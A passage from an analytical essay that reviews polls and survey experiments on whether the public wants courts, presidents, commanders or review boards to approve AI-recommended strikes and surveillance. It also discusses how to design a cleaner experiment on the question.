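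Some of these people may have been consistent if they wanted approval as a rule but allowed exceptions, such as a ship's defences shooting down an incoming aircraft too quickly for anyone to approve it. Pollsters would have to describe such exceptions to find out whether people accept them. The questionnaire could also have confused people, because it asked a yes-or-no question but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

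People preferred human control before the dispute, and not only in the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos carried out in January 2026 in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. The survey covered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the AI advised a human in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another, and acted by itself in the third. Support was lower for the lethal uses and fell as the AI gained autonomy. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

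Jungherr and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of support across the six uses was believing that AI is beneficial in general, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. These are correlations, but they suggest that people who dislike AI recommending a strike may object more to AI itself than to how its recommendations are approved. YouGov's March poll is consistent with this. Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society backed the companies over the military by 52% to 18%, while those who expected positive effects favoured the military by 45% to 40%.

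Public opinion is less clear on AI that proposes targets for a human to approve, which is how the Pentagon describes its current practice. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, in which 51% opposed "the military using AI to select military targets" and 36% supported it. "Select" could mean that software suggests a target or that it makes the final choice. If Quinnipiac's respondents shared the views of ITIF's, at least 15% of Americans would accept AI selecting targets and also insist that a human decide (79% plus 36%, minus 100%). The 51% opposed could include people who object to any use of AI in targeting and people who were thinking only of autonomous weapons.

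The poll also followed reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Opposition to AI target selection was strongest among the youngest adults. Generation Z (born from 1997 onwards) opposed it by 69% to 24%, while the oldest group (born between 1928 and 1945) supported it by 47% to 32%.

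People might want a human to approve strikes because they think AI makes too many mistakes. In the ITIF poll, 75% said the technology was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight, and the word "yet" suggests that better software could change their minds. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both the AI and a human, 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the AI. People may still want both for the sake of accuracy, since two readers may catch different mistakes. But the result suggests that a more accurate targeting system wouldn't by itself end the demand for human approval, though an officer with a target in view has less time than a patient waiting for a scan to be read.

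### A review board or a judge

ITIF's poll came closest to asking people to choose between institutions. When asked whom they trust with AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics review board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, while 25% were not sure. The published memo does not list the other options or give shares for the courts, Congress or the president. It ranks the military and AI companies joint second, so no unlisted option can have received more than about 14%. If respondents could choose only one answer, the unlisted options together received about 25%.

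The board's lead is therefore real but small, and it is unclear what respondents thought the board would do. "AI decisions" could mean decisions about AI, which would make the board a rule-setter, or decisions made with AI's help, which might make it an authoriser. The board also benefits from being hypothetical, because people know what they dislike about Congress and the military but can imagine a board of wise, expert and impartial members. Review boards were popular in the Brookings poll too, where 67% thought that companies should have one for AI, but the companies would have run those boards themselves.

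Surveillance is the only area where a poll named who should authorise individual decisions. In the ITIF poll, 46% said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court-issued warrant, which means a judge would have to approve each search. That is not a majority, but some of the rest probably wanted no AI surveillance at all, since 54% of respondents in the same poll called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy. The memo does not break down the other answers, so it is unclear how many people thought a warrant was too strict or too weak a requirement.

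ITIF also reports that 70% agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. This is a belief about the law rather than a preference, but it may help explain why a warrant seems natural for surveillance. Americans already expect police to get a warrant before searching a house, while no court approves military strikes, so respondents who pick a warrant may be choosing what is familiar.

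Support for AI surveillance depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. When Quinnipiac asked about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", 45% of Americans were in favour and 44% against. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze" citizens' communications and movements, only 24% said yes. Quinnipiac's respondents could have been picturing a drone watching an enemy base, which needs no warrant. Neither question mentioned a judge, so the polls don't measure how much a warrant would raise support.

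The Demand Progress poll covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the secret court approves procedures but not individual targets. Among likely voters, 12% wanted Congress to renew it unchanged, 37% wanted it to lapse, and another 37% wanted it renewed only with restrictions on buying personal data. The poll offered no other reform, so voters could not choose to require a judge's approval for each search.

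### How much respondents knew

Most people had heard little or nothing about the dispute when polled. In the ITIF poll, 12% had heard "a lot" and 56% "not much" or "nothing at all". That was two days before Hegseth publicly announced the designation, so awareness probably grew in March. But people paid little attention to military AI even when the United States was using it in the war with Iran. A later survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov found that 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about that use, according to Mother Jones. The magazine's figures for those who had heard a little and those who had heard nothing can't both be right, because together with the 8% they exceed 100%.

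Respondents who know so little get most of their information from the pollster's description. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules limit military uses "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Of those voters, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. The description included a reasonable motive for Anthropic's rules but presented Hegseth's position only as an absolute demand. A fair summary of his case would have added that elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters.

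In ITIF's poll, 47% of all adults called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. Among adults who were aware of the dispute, the figures were 50% and 35%. Aware adults were more likely to choose one of these views, but the gap between the two was similar, at 15 points compared with 18 among all adults. This gives a rough idea of what knowledge might change, but people who follow the news differ from those who don't, so it can't show how unaware adults would answer if they knew more.

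The sponsors were not neutral either. Around the time of its poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation's vice-president for policy signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. Morning Consult began its memo for ITIF by accusing the Pentagon of "threats and ultimatums". A sponsor's influence is easiest to see when a question leaves out an obvious option, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's did. That influence is unlikely to have produced the agreement on human control, since Jungherr and colleagues found a similar preference in an academic survey conducted before the dispute.

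### Institutions or the people in charge of them

When people answered questions about "the military" or "the government" in 2026, they were partly judging Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth. How much Democrats and Republicans differed depended on whether a question involved the administration. If people were judging only the institutions, the difference should have been about the same either way.

| What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
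|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force (ITIF) | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Monitoring Americans with AI without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment (ITIF) | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| AI surveillance only of specific targets, with a warrant (ITIF) | 45% | 51% | 6 |
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits (ITIF) | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict use (ITIF) | 58% | 43% | 15 |
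| Oppose emergency laws to force companies to comply (ITIF) | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Companies should be able to restrict military use (YouGov) | 64% | 24% | 40 |
| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Supporters of the two parties agree about human control and roughly agree about warrants. The gap between them grows as the questions get closer to the dispute, and it is by far the widest on the question that mentions Hegseth. The ITIF rows are the clearest evidence because the same people answered those questions on the same day, and the gap ranged from 0 to 28 points. YouGov and Change Research conducted their polls after the designation, when supporters of both parties had had time to learn their own party's position.

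Trump may not explain all of the difference between the parties. Democrats worry more about AI. In September, 53% of them called its risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Republicans may also trust the armed forces more whoever is president. On the other hand, Republicans have traditionally defended private companies against government orders, yet here most of them sided with the government. The agreement on human control is also limited as evidence, because neither party's leaders argue for letting machines decide alone, so voters had no party line to follow.

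Distrust also extends beyond the president to both parties and to government policy. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by Scripps News before the midterm elections, found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle it. In May, two-thirds of Americans had doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Most Democrats and independents shared this doubt, while Republicans were divided.

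Yet about 8 in 10 respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want the government to do a job and still expect it to do it badly. This may help explain why an independent board came top in February, though a board appointed by the president might be much less popular. Newer polls have not resolved the question. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but we can't infer from people's worry about AI whom they want in charge of it.

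The best evidence that people's views depend on who holds office comes from questions about war powers that did not involve AI. Goldberg's pooled surveys showed that Republicans cared less about congressional approval once Trump had used force. The Institute for Global Affairs' *War President* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate survey of 1,000 Americans on 24–27 April. Only 32% of Republicans thought such approval necessary, and overall support for it had fallen sharply since the previous autumn. The difference was that a Republican president had gone to war, while Congress remained the same institution. Pollsters could test whether views on AI also depend on who holds office by repeating the March 2026 questions, word for word, under a Democratic president.

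## Experiments that vary who approves a strike

Researchers can use vignette experiments to measure how much a different authoriser changes people's view of the same strike, which the polls couldn't do. They have mostly varied approval from abroad and the legality of the action, and rarely which domestic body gives approval. None of the experiments below involved AI.

### Approval by allies

In March 2021 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who studies drone warfare, surveyed 555 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money. He reported the results in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022). All the respondents read that a fictional Country A had used a drone to kill a terrorist in Country B. Lushenko randomly assigned them to five groups and varied two details across four of them. Country A either let its allies approve its strikes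 through coalition operations or preferred to strike without consulting anyone. It also either used a few drones on the battlefield, which Lushenko calls tactical use, or made drones central to its national strategy. The fifth group read neither detail.

Respondents rated the moral legitimacy of the strike from 1 to 10, with an average of 6.2. Allied approval raised the rating by nearly one point when Country A used drones tactically, but made little difference when it used them strategically. Respondents also held a country that acted alone slightly more responsible for the one civilian death, by nearly half a point.

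Each group had only about 111 people. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.66 points. The one-point effect is therefore probably real, but its true size could be from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. The sample was also younger, whiter and more educated than the country's population.

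Lushenko told every respondent that the strike had killed one civilian and a terrorist who was planning an attack on Country A. This strengthens the design, because people who read about allied approval couldn't assume that this particular strike had been more accurate. But they could still have assumed, for instance, that allies would share the burden of a war, and a country that prefers not to consult anyone may have sounded arrogant. The strategic version has a similar problem, because it described a country with the most drones in the world and bases across the globe, which many Americans must have recognised as their own.

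The definition of acting alone is a bigger problem for anyone interested in who authorises strikes. Lushenko calls constraint "unilateral" if only officials of the attacking country restrain the strike, so the term would cover an American commander, the president, Congress and a drone court. Some respondents evidently valued a check from abroad, but the experiment could not measure which check they would want at home. In *Drone Strike*, a later review of the research, Lushenko (2023) argues that leaders, not countries, authorise strikes. If so, stories about "Country A" leave out the person respondents may care about most.

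### UN approval in France and the United States

Lushenko and Cornell colleagues Shyam Raman and Sarah Kreps later surveyed about 1,800 people in France and the United States. Hanchett (2022) reports in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* that strikes with international approval, for example from the UN, got more support in both countries and seemed more legitimate. French respondents thought unilateral strikes less legitimate, whoever carried them out, while Americans were more forgiving of unilateral strikes by the United States. Hanchett gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from his account whether UN approval would turn majority opposition to a strike into majority support.

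UN approval is also an unusual form of authorisation, because the Security Council normally authorises a military operation and leaves the choice of targets to the countries taking part. Its role is closer to setting rules than to approving individual strikes. Hanchett reports that France sought UN backing before it killed the leader of the Islamic State in western Africa in 2021, but respondents may still have pictured "approval" as something much closer to a judge signing a warrant than to what diplomats do.

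Brookings' *What makes a drone strike "legitimate" in the eyes of the public?* describes an experiment with 914 Americans and 909 French people. The sample sizes are so close to the other report's that both may describe the same survey, in which case they aren't independent evidence. Respondents were split into nine groups. Eight each read a story with a different combination of tactical or strategic use, unilateral or multilateral constraint, and one civilian death or none, and the ninth was a control group. All nine groups rated the strike's legitimacy from 1 to 10.

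French respondents gave their highest ratings to tactical strikes under multilateral constraint, whether or not a civilian died. Americans preferred strategic strikes. They had no preference between unilateral and multilateral constraint if no civilian died, but rated the strike as more legitimate under multilateral constraint if a civilian died.

This partly contradicts the earlier experiment, in which Americans preferred tactical strikes with allied approval. With about 100 Americans in each group, chance could explain the difference. In both experiments, though, allied approval helped when a civilian died. A civilian always died in the first experiment, and in the second, approval improved Americans' ratings only when one did.

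### Why the two publics differ

The simplest explanation is that each public prefers what it is used to. France usually seeks UN approval for its strikes, and the United States usually doesn't. Chapa points out in *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (2025), a review of Lushenko and Raman's book on the survey, that the pattern held even when the researchers hid the name of the country. Pride may also play a part. The kind of strike Americans liked best was the one they most associated with a feeling of national superiority (73%), while the kind the French liked best had the lowest figure (42%).

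Americans and the French may also want outside approval for different reasons. The American pattern makes sense if approval serves as insurance. People have little reason to ask who approved a strike that goes well, but when a strike kills a bystander, the agreement of other countries suggests that the attacker was not reckless. The French seem to value approval more on principle, because it mattered to them even when nothing went wrong.

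The researchers tried to measure the reasons with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief accounts for. Brookings reports that French respondents' belief that military force has a role in world affairs accounted for roughly 20% of the effect of multilateral approval on legitimacy. The belief that great powers are responsible for global security accounted for 7.5%, and sensitivity to civilian casualties for nearly as much. Even if these shares don't overlap, about two-thirds of the effect is unexplained.

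Americans mostly emphasised international law, which is strange given that they were the public more relaxed about strikes without UN approval. Brookings suggests that Americans may see drones as a way to uphold international law, so they could consider their own country's strikes legal even without outside approval. But the researchers randomised only the stories, not people's beliefs, so people who already liked a strike may have cited the law to justify it.

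A country with no drone strikes of its own would be a better place to test the habit explanation. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, none of which was using drones for offensive counterterrorism. If the French want UN approval only because they are used to it, Italians and Germans should care less. But Alparone and colleagues told respondents that their own government was carrying out the strike alone, so their results don't show what effect UN approval would have had.

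Officials can't use their own reactions as a guide to the public's. In *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020) reported an experiment on both American foreign-policy elites and a representative sample of the public, in which the elites responded more strongly to multilateral approval. A former diplomat designing an approval process for strikes might therefore expect allied consent to reassure voters more than it does.

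Chapa also doubts that respondents knew what they were rating. The survey defined legitimacy as how right or wrong the strike seemed, described the country's general practice, and then asked how legitimate its use of "the drone strike" was. Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher who admits that he is not a trained social scientist, argues that people judge whether systems are legitimate and whether actions are right or wrong. Someone could think that a court is the proper body to decide but that it was wrong to approve this strike. The survey's single scale couldn't record both views, because a low rating would look like a rejection of the court and a high rating would look like approval of the strike.

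### Legal authority matters less than dead civilians

Before this work on allies and the UN, Kreps tested whether Americans care about a strike's legal basis. She suspected that polls showed high support for drones because pollsters adopted the government's assumptions. Pollsters typically asked about killing "suspected terrorists" without mentioning that the targets might not be terrorists, that other people might die, or that the strike might lack lawful authorisation.

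Kreps's experiment, described in Good Authority, used a 3×3 design with nine versions of the question. Respondents read either nothing extra about the conduct of the strikes, wording that raised doubts about whether the people hit were really combatants, or wording about harm to civilians. They also read either nothing extra about legal authorisation, a concern about domestic law, or a concern about international law.

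In the control version, about 52% supported the strikes. Doubts about combatant status or harm to civilians cut support by 23 to 25 points, to between 27% and 29%. Concerns about legal authorisation also lowered support, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Kreps's experiment doesn't show whether Americans care who authorises a strike, because it varied whether the strikes had a legal basis, not which institution provided it. An effect that isn't statistically significant may also be real but small, and the phrase "authorised under international law" is abstract compared with the thought of dead children. Nylen and Carpenter also complained that the questions assumed an armed conflict, and people who think a war is under way may see no need for further permission.

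Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace later found that legal arguments can influence public opinion if a named organisation makes them. Their *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (2016) reports an experiment in which some members of a representative American sample read criticism of drone strikes from international bodies and non-governmental organisations. Legal criticism influenced people more than criticism about whether the strikes worked. According to Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes*, the organisations' criticism also influenced people more than the US government's claims that drones were legal and effective.

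The two results may be consistent because "legal" can refer both to permission to use force and to how soldiers must behave when they use it, including the duty to spare civilians. Critics who invoke the law are usually also telling people about civilian deaths, which Kreps had already shown to be very persuasive. Alparone and colleagues found that raising ethical and moral concerns reduced support for drone strikes in Italy, Poland and Germany too. A government that wants public support for strikes would probably gain more by reducing civilian deaths than by getting a court's approval.

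### The president or the presidency

When respondents read that "the president approved the strike", they may be judging the office or the person who holds it. Braman's experiment in *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority* (2016) offers a way to compare the two, although it was not about drones. She tested 221 undergraduates in January 2012 and 246 Mechanical Turk workers in February 2013.

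Braman first asked participants how satisfied they were with President Obama. They then read a mock newspaper article in which he was considering acting on his own authority, either to raise the limit on government borrowing or to send troops to Somalia during a famine. She also randomly varied whether legal experts agreed that Obama had the authority, disagreed among themselves, or agreed that he lacked it, and whether a poll found that 85% or 15% of Americans supported the action. Finally, she asked whether he should do it and, separately, whether it would be a legitimate use of presidential power, on a scale of 1 to 7. Chapa found that the French and American survey did not separate these two questions.

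| Average legitimacy rating (1 to 7) | Undergraduates | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that he has authority | 5.37 | 4.69 |
| Experts are divided | 4.28 | 4.36 |
| Experts agree that he lacks authority | 3.39 | 3.16 |
| Respondent satisfied with Obama, or neutral | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Respondent dissatisfied with Obama | 3.74 | 3.47 |

Moving from no authority to clear authority raised legitimacy ratings by 2.0 points among undergraduates and 1.5 among the online sample. The gap between respondents who were satisfied with Obama or neutral and those who were dissatisfied was about 1.2 or 1.3 points. So respondents' views of the presidency did not depend entirely on their opinion of Obama, but that opinion mattered nearly as much as whether he had authority to act. Public support for the action made no significant difference. Neither did whether the action concerned debt or Somalia,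 which is slight evidence that people apply similar standards to different presidential powers.

Legal authority had much less effect on whether people thought Obama *should* act. It made a modest difference among undergraduates and no significant difference in the online sample. This may explain why Kreps found so little effect of legal wording. She measured support, and Braman's results suggest that the law affects whether people think a president is entitled to act more than whether they want him to. An experiment comparing courts with commanders could likewise understate or overstate the effect of who approves if it asked only one of these questions.

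Satisfaction with Obama also mattered most when experts agreed that he lacked legal authority. In that case, it explained 21% of the variation in undergraduates' legitimacy ratings and 18% in the online sample. When experts agreed that he had authority, it explained 9% in the online sample and had no significant effect among undergraduates. The legality of drone strikes outside war zones is disputed, so people's responses to "the president approved it" probably depend largely on what they think of the current president.

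Braman could randomise the experts' opinion but not people's satisfaction with Obama, and those who disliked him may have differed in other ways, such as being more suspicious of government. Satisfaction was linked to legitimacy in most conditions even after she accounted for party, though often weakly. Because the study covered only one president, she also couldn't check whether the same people would have answered the same way about a Republican. Goldberg's figures on congressional approval suggest that many wouldn't have, since each party wanted more checks on the other's president.

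The strike itself can change people's opinion of the president. Boddery and Klein, in *Presidential Use of Diversionary Drone Force and Public Support* (2021), surveyed 1,198 Americans to test whether presidents can use drones to distract voters from problems at home. A successful strike raised approval of the president despite a weak economy. Researchers who want to separate the effect of the office from opinions of the person holding it should therefore ask about the president before respondents read about the strike, as Braman did. If they ask afterwards, people who liked the strike will report liking the president more, and their approval of the president will wrongly look like the reason they accepted the strike.

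### What "a court approved it" implies

Suppose a researcher tells half of her respondents that a commander approved an AI-recommended strike and tells the other half that a court did. If the second group is more supportive, she can't conclude that people trust courts more than commanders, because that group may also have assumed that the evidence was stronger, fewer civilians were nearby and the decision was less rushed.

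Methodologists call the missing condition information equivalence. It holds if changing the authoriser in a story doesn't change what respondents believe about anything else that matters to them. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the two groups alike only before they read the story.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that the percentage of people who support a strike follows this rule:

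support = 20 + (0.5 × perceived chance of guilt, in %) − (4 × expected civilian deaths) + 3 if a court approved it

The 3 points at the end are the effect of the court itself, which the researcher wants to measure. She runs the study twice. The first time, she names only the authoriser and lets people guess the rest. The second time, she also tells everyone that the target is 80% likely to be guilty and that two civilians are likely to die.

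| Story | Perceived chance of guilt | Expected civilian deaths | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander approved, facts not stated | 70% | 3 | 43% |
| Court approved, facts not stated | 86% | 2 | 58% |
| Commander approved, facts stated | 80% | 2 | 52% |
| Court approved, facts stated | 80% | 2 | 55% |

In the first study, the court's advantage is 15 points. Eight come from the belief that the target is more likely to be guilty (16 × 0.5), four from the belief that one fewer civilian will die, and three from the court's involvement itself. Only the last three points remain in the second study. A commander with better evidence and a safer plan could have gained the other 12 without a judge.

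These numbers are made up, but the problem is unlikely to be minor. Kreps found that a sentence about doubtful targets or civilian harm moved support by more than 20 points. If the word "court" changes beliefs about guilt and civilian deaths even slightly, the resulting change in support could easily be larger than any effect of the court itself.

A government needs both figures because their usefulness depends on whether real drone courts would make strikes more accurate. If they would, the 15-point figure is arguably more useful. People want judges because they expect them to demand evidence, and removing that expectation removes the reason for having a court. But if the courts would approve nearly everything, as some critics of the proposal predict, then 12 of the 15 points depend on a false belief, and support might disappear once people saw how the court worked.

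Even when respondents are given the same facts, their beliefs may differ depending on who approves the strike. They might trust the 80% estimate more after a judge has reviewed it. The researcher can reduce this problem by saying that the same outside analysts made the estimates before anyone approved the strike. After respondents have judged the strike, she can ask how likely they think it is that the target was guilty and how many civilians they expect to die. If people in the court group still give more reassuring answers, she hasn't isolated the court's effect.

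Studies often change several things at once. In one scenario from *Chaplains and the Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, which studied US Army chaplains, commanders approve strikes in UN-sanctioned conflict zones where US troops are on the ground, despite the likelihood of some civilian casualties. The scenario is realistic, but a chaplain who disliked it could have been objecting to the casualties, the war or the commanders' judgement.

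### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to randomly assign a court, a president or a commander to approve the same AI-recommended strike. Such a study would not be hard to design. Every respondent would read about one named militant whom an AI system had recommended as a target, with the same evidence, the same expected civilian deaths and the same two days to decide. Only the authoriser would differ between groups. The story would have to say that the law allows that authoriser to approve the strike, because Braman's results show that doubts about legal authority lower legitimacy by themselves.

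The design could then randomly vary two more details. Half of the respondents would not read the evidence or the expected deaths, so that the researcher could measure how much people infer from the word "court", as in the invented example. For half, human analysts would have recommended the target instead of the AI system. Without this second change, the researcher could not tell whether a preference for courts has anything to do with AI, since people may want a judge to approve any targeted killing. Other experiments address the separate question of whether people want a human to approve at all, by comparing human with machine control.

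Respondents would need to answer at least two questions at the end, one on whether the strike should go ahead and one on whether this was the right body to decide. The second should include the answer that nobody should be able to approve such a killing. The researcher would ask respondents beforehand what they think of the current president, and could tell some of them that the decision falls to a future president whose party isn't known yet. If support for letting the president decide differs much between that group and the rest, people were judging the current president.

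Approval also gives people information about the case, because the court could have refused. The researcher could avoid this by ending the story before the decision and asking who should make it. She could also include versions in which the court or the commander refuses. Someone who supports the court only when it approves wants the strike and is using the court to justify it. If a respondent favours the strike but accepts the court's refusal, she has shown that she wants the court to decide.

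The main obstacle is sample size. When support is near 50%, a researcher needs about 3,100 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two authorisers. She needs about 12,500 for the same chance of detecting a five-point change in the court's advantage when the recommendation comes from AI instead of human analysts, because she is comparing two differences and each has its own error. Lushenko's first experiment had 555 respondents. A conjoint experiment would need fewer, since each respondent judges several strikes, but seeing the authoriser change between strikes would make it obvious what the researcher was studying.

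## Experiments on whether a human must approve an AI system's use of force

In the experiments on allies and legal authority, people always decided whom to kill, and what varied was who had agreed to it. Other experiments vary whether a person decides at all. In most of them, respondents compare a drone that a human pilot controls with one whose software picks the target. Courts and presidents are not among the options, but the results help to explain what people want from an authoriser. Someone who insists on a human because machines make too many mistakes should want the human who makes the fewest, while any human should satisfy someone who thinks that only people may take a life.

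Research on this began with polls. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40% of all respondents who were strongly opposed, and 26% at least somewhat favoured them. Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, but a representative sample of 1,000 includes only a handful of them. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative ran an international online poll. Millar and Moon (2015) discuss it alongside other surveys on military drones in *How to Engage the Public*, and warn that the design of many such surveys can bias the answers, for example by asking about one specific use instead of what is new in the technology. A later Ipsos poll of 18,795 people, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that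 22% supported the weapons, though Indians favoured them by 50% to 37%.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, objected to such polls in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 post on Carpenter's blog, because they mix up people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons. A pacifist, for example, will oppose autonomous weapons because they are weapons. An experiment can avoid this problem by describing to respondents two weapons that differ only in whether a human or the weapon picks the target.

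### Principle or expected results

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often argue from principle. In 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that remote weapons reduce the people they target "to data points", according to Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*. If the public objects to autonomous weapons for this reason, people should still prefer a human even when the machine would kill fewer civilians by mistake. If they object because they expect autonomous weapons to hit the wrong targets, their opposition should fade once they believe that the software is more accurate than a pilot.

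Opponents of autonomous weapons most often say they object on principle. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, cite a 2020 Ipsos survey in which 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical malfunctions. These answers may not reflect opponents' actual reasons, because people don't always know why they hold a view and "it crosses a moral line" is easy to agree with.

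People who tell a pollster that autonomous weapons cross a moral line may hold quite different views. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends both on moral conviction and on whether their concern is with a weapon's inherent characteristics or with its outcomes. For example, a woman with a deep moral conviction that armies must kill as few civilians as possible might oppose autonomous weapons because she expects them to make mistakes. If they turned out to make fewer mistakes than pilots, the same conviction would oblige her to support them. Her neighbour, who thinks no machine should ever take a life, would still oppose them. In a 2020 draft of the article, Horowitz and Maxey suggested that attitudes may reflect uncertainty about whether the weapons work as much as they reflect moral qualms.

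### A commander chooses between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the two explanations on 999 American adults in June 2022. Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group, in Nigeria. The force had found a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander was choosing between two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one drone, while a computer program would choose it for the other without further human input. Either drone might kill civilians mistaken for insurgents. Respondents said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

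The researchers varied what people read about the risk of such mistakes. One group received no further information. Others read that data from previous operations showed the risk was the same for both drones, modestly higher for the piloted drone, or much higher for the piloted drone.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
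| Modestly higher with a human pilot | about 61% |
| Much higher with a human pilot | about 66% |

The 7% is the study's own figure, and the other percentages follow from its odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't, so 7% corresponds to odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075. Stating that the risks were equal doubled the odds to 0.15, which is a share of 13%. Making the pilot modestly riskier multiplied the odds by a further 10.2, to 1.55, or 61%. Going from a modestly to a much riskier pilot multiplied the odds by only 1.24, which was not statistically significant.

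Only 7% of respondents who read nothing about risk chose the autonomous drone, partly because people assumed it was more dangerous. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 300 other Americans to estimate the risks, the average answers were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Correcting this belief made little difference by itself, since about 87% still wanted the human pilot when the risks were equal.

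Most people prefer a human when there is no downside, but most give up that preference if it would put even slightly more civilians at risk. This is a reason to be cautious about ITIF's poll, in which 79% of Americans wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. The poll question didn't mention any downside, and the experiment suggests that many of the 79% would have answered differently if it had.

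About a third of respondents still preferred the human pilot even when he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake, so roughly a third at most objected on principle, whatever the consequences. The true share is probably lower, because some respondents may not have believed the risk figures. A real government would find it harder to convince people of such figures than the researchers did with a made-up scenario, since critics would dispute its data and the first televised accident would sway people more than statistics. The researchers recruited respondents through an online survey platform whose users tend to be younger, more liberal and better educated than other Americans, and quotas for party and gender only partly corrected this.

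### Accountability and dignity

Another objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody would be to blame for their mistakes, because it seems unfair to punish a commander for something he couldn't foresee and a program can't be punished. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore told a fifth group that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising them and would be held accountable for unlawful killings. This group was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than the group told only that the risks were equal.

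This is the closest the experiment comes to testing an authoriser, but the result is less informative than it looks. The two groups had about 190 and 200 people, so the margin of error on the difference between them is nearly 7 points. Since only about 13% chose the autonomous drone to begin with, the sentence about officers could have raised support by nearly half without the researchers detecting it. A commander also ordered the strike in every version of the story, so respondents may already have had someone to blame. Some may also have doubted that the army would punish its officers.

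In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to hold anyone morally responsible. But those who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone, so people apparently did not base their choice on accountability.

To test the argument about dignity, the researchers surveyed their original respondents again a month later, and 836 answered. These respondents rated how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also read about a prison system considering an autonomous machine for executions, and said whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored high on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.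 This is a correlation, and it is partly circular, because anyone who agrees that only humans may kill humans has nearly answered the question about drones. Even so, concern for dignity mattered much less when the piloted drone was the riskier one.

Most people don't seem to think about the matter in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the drones. However, 41% thought it less ethical for a program to kill someone than for a pilot to do so. Beliefs about ethics, accuracy and the chance of completing the mission all helped to predict which drone people chose, though that analysis used only about 160 people. One respondent wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Some people therefore do object on principle, but for most people the objection isn't strong enough to outweigh civilian lives.

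### Other countries and other pressures

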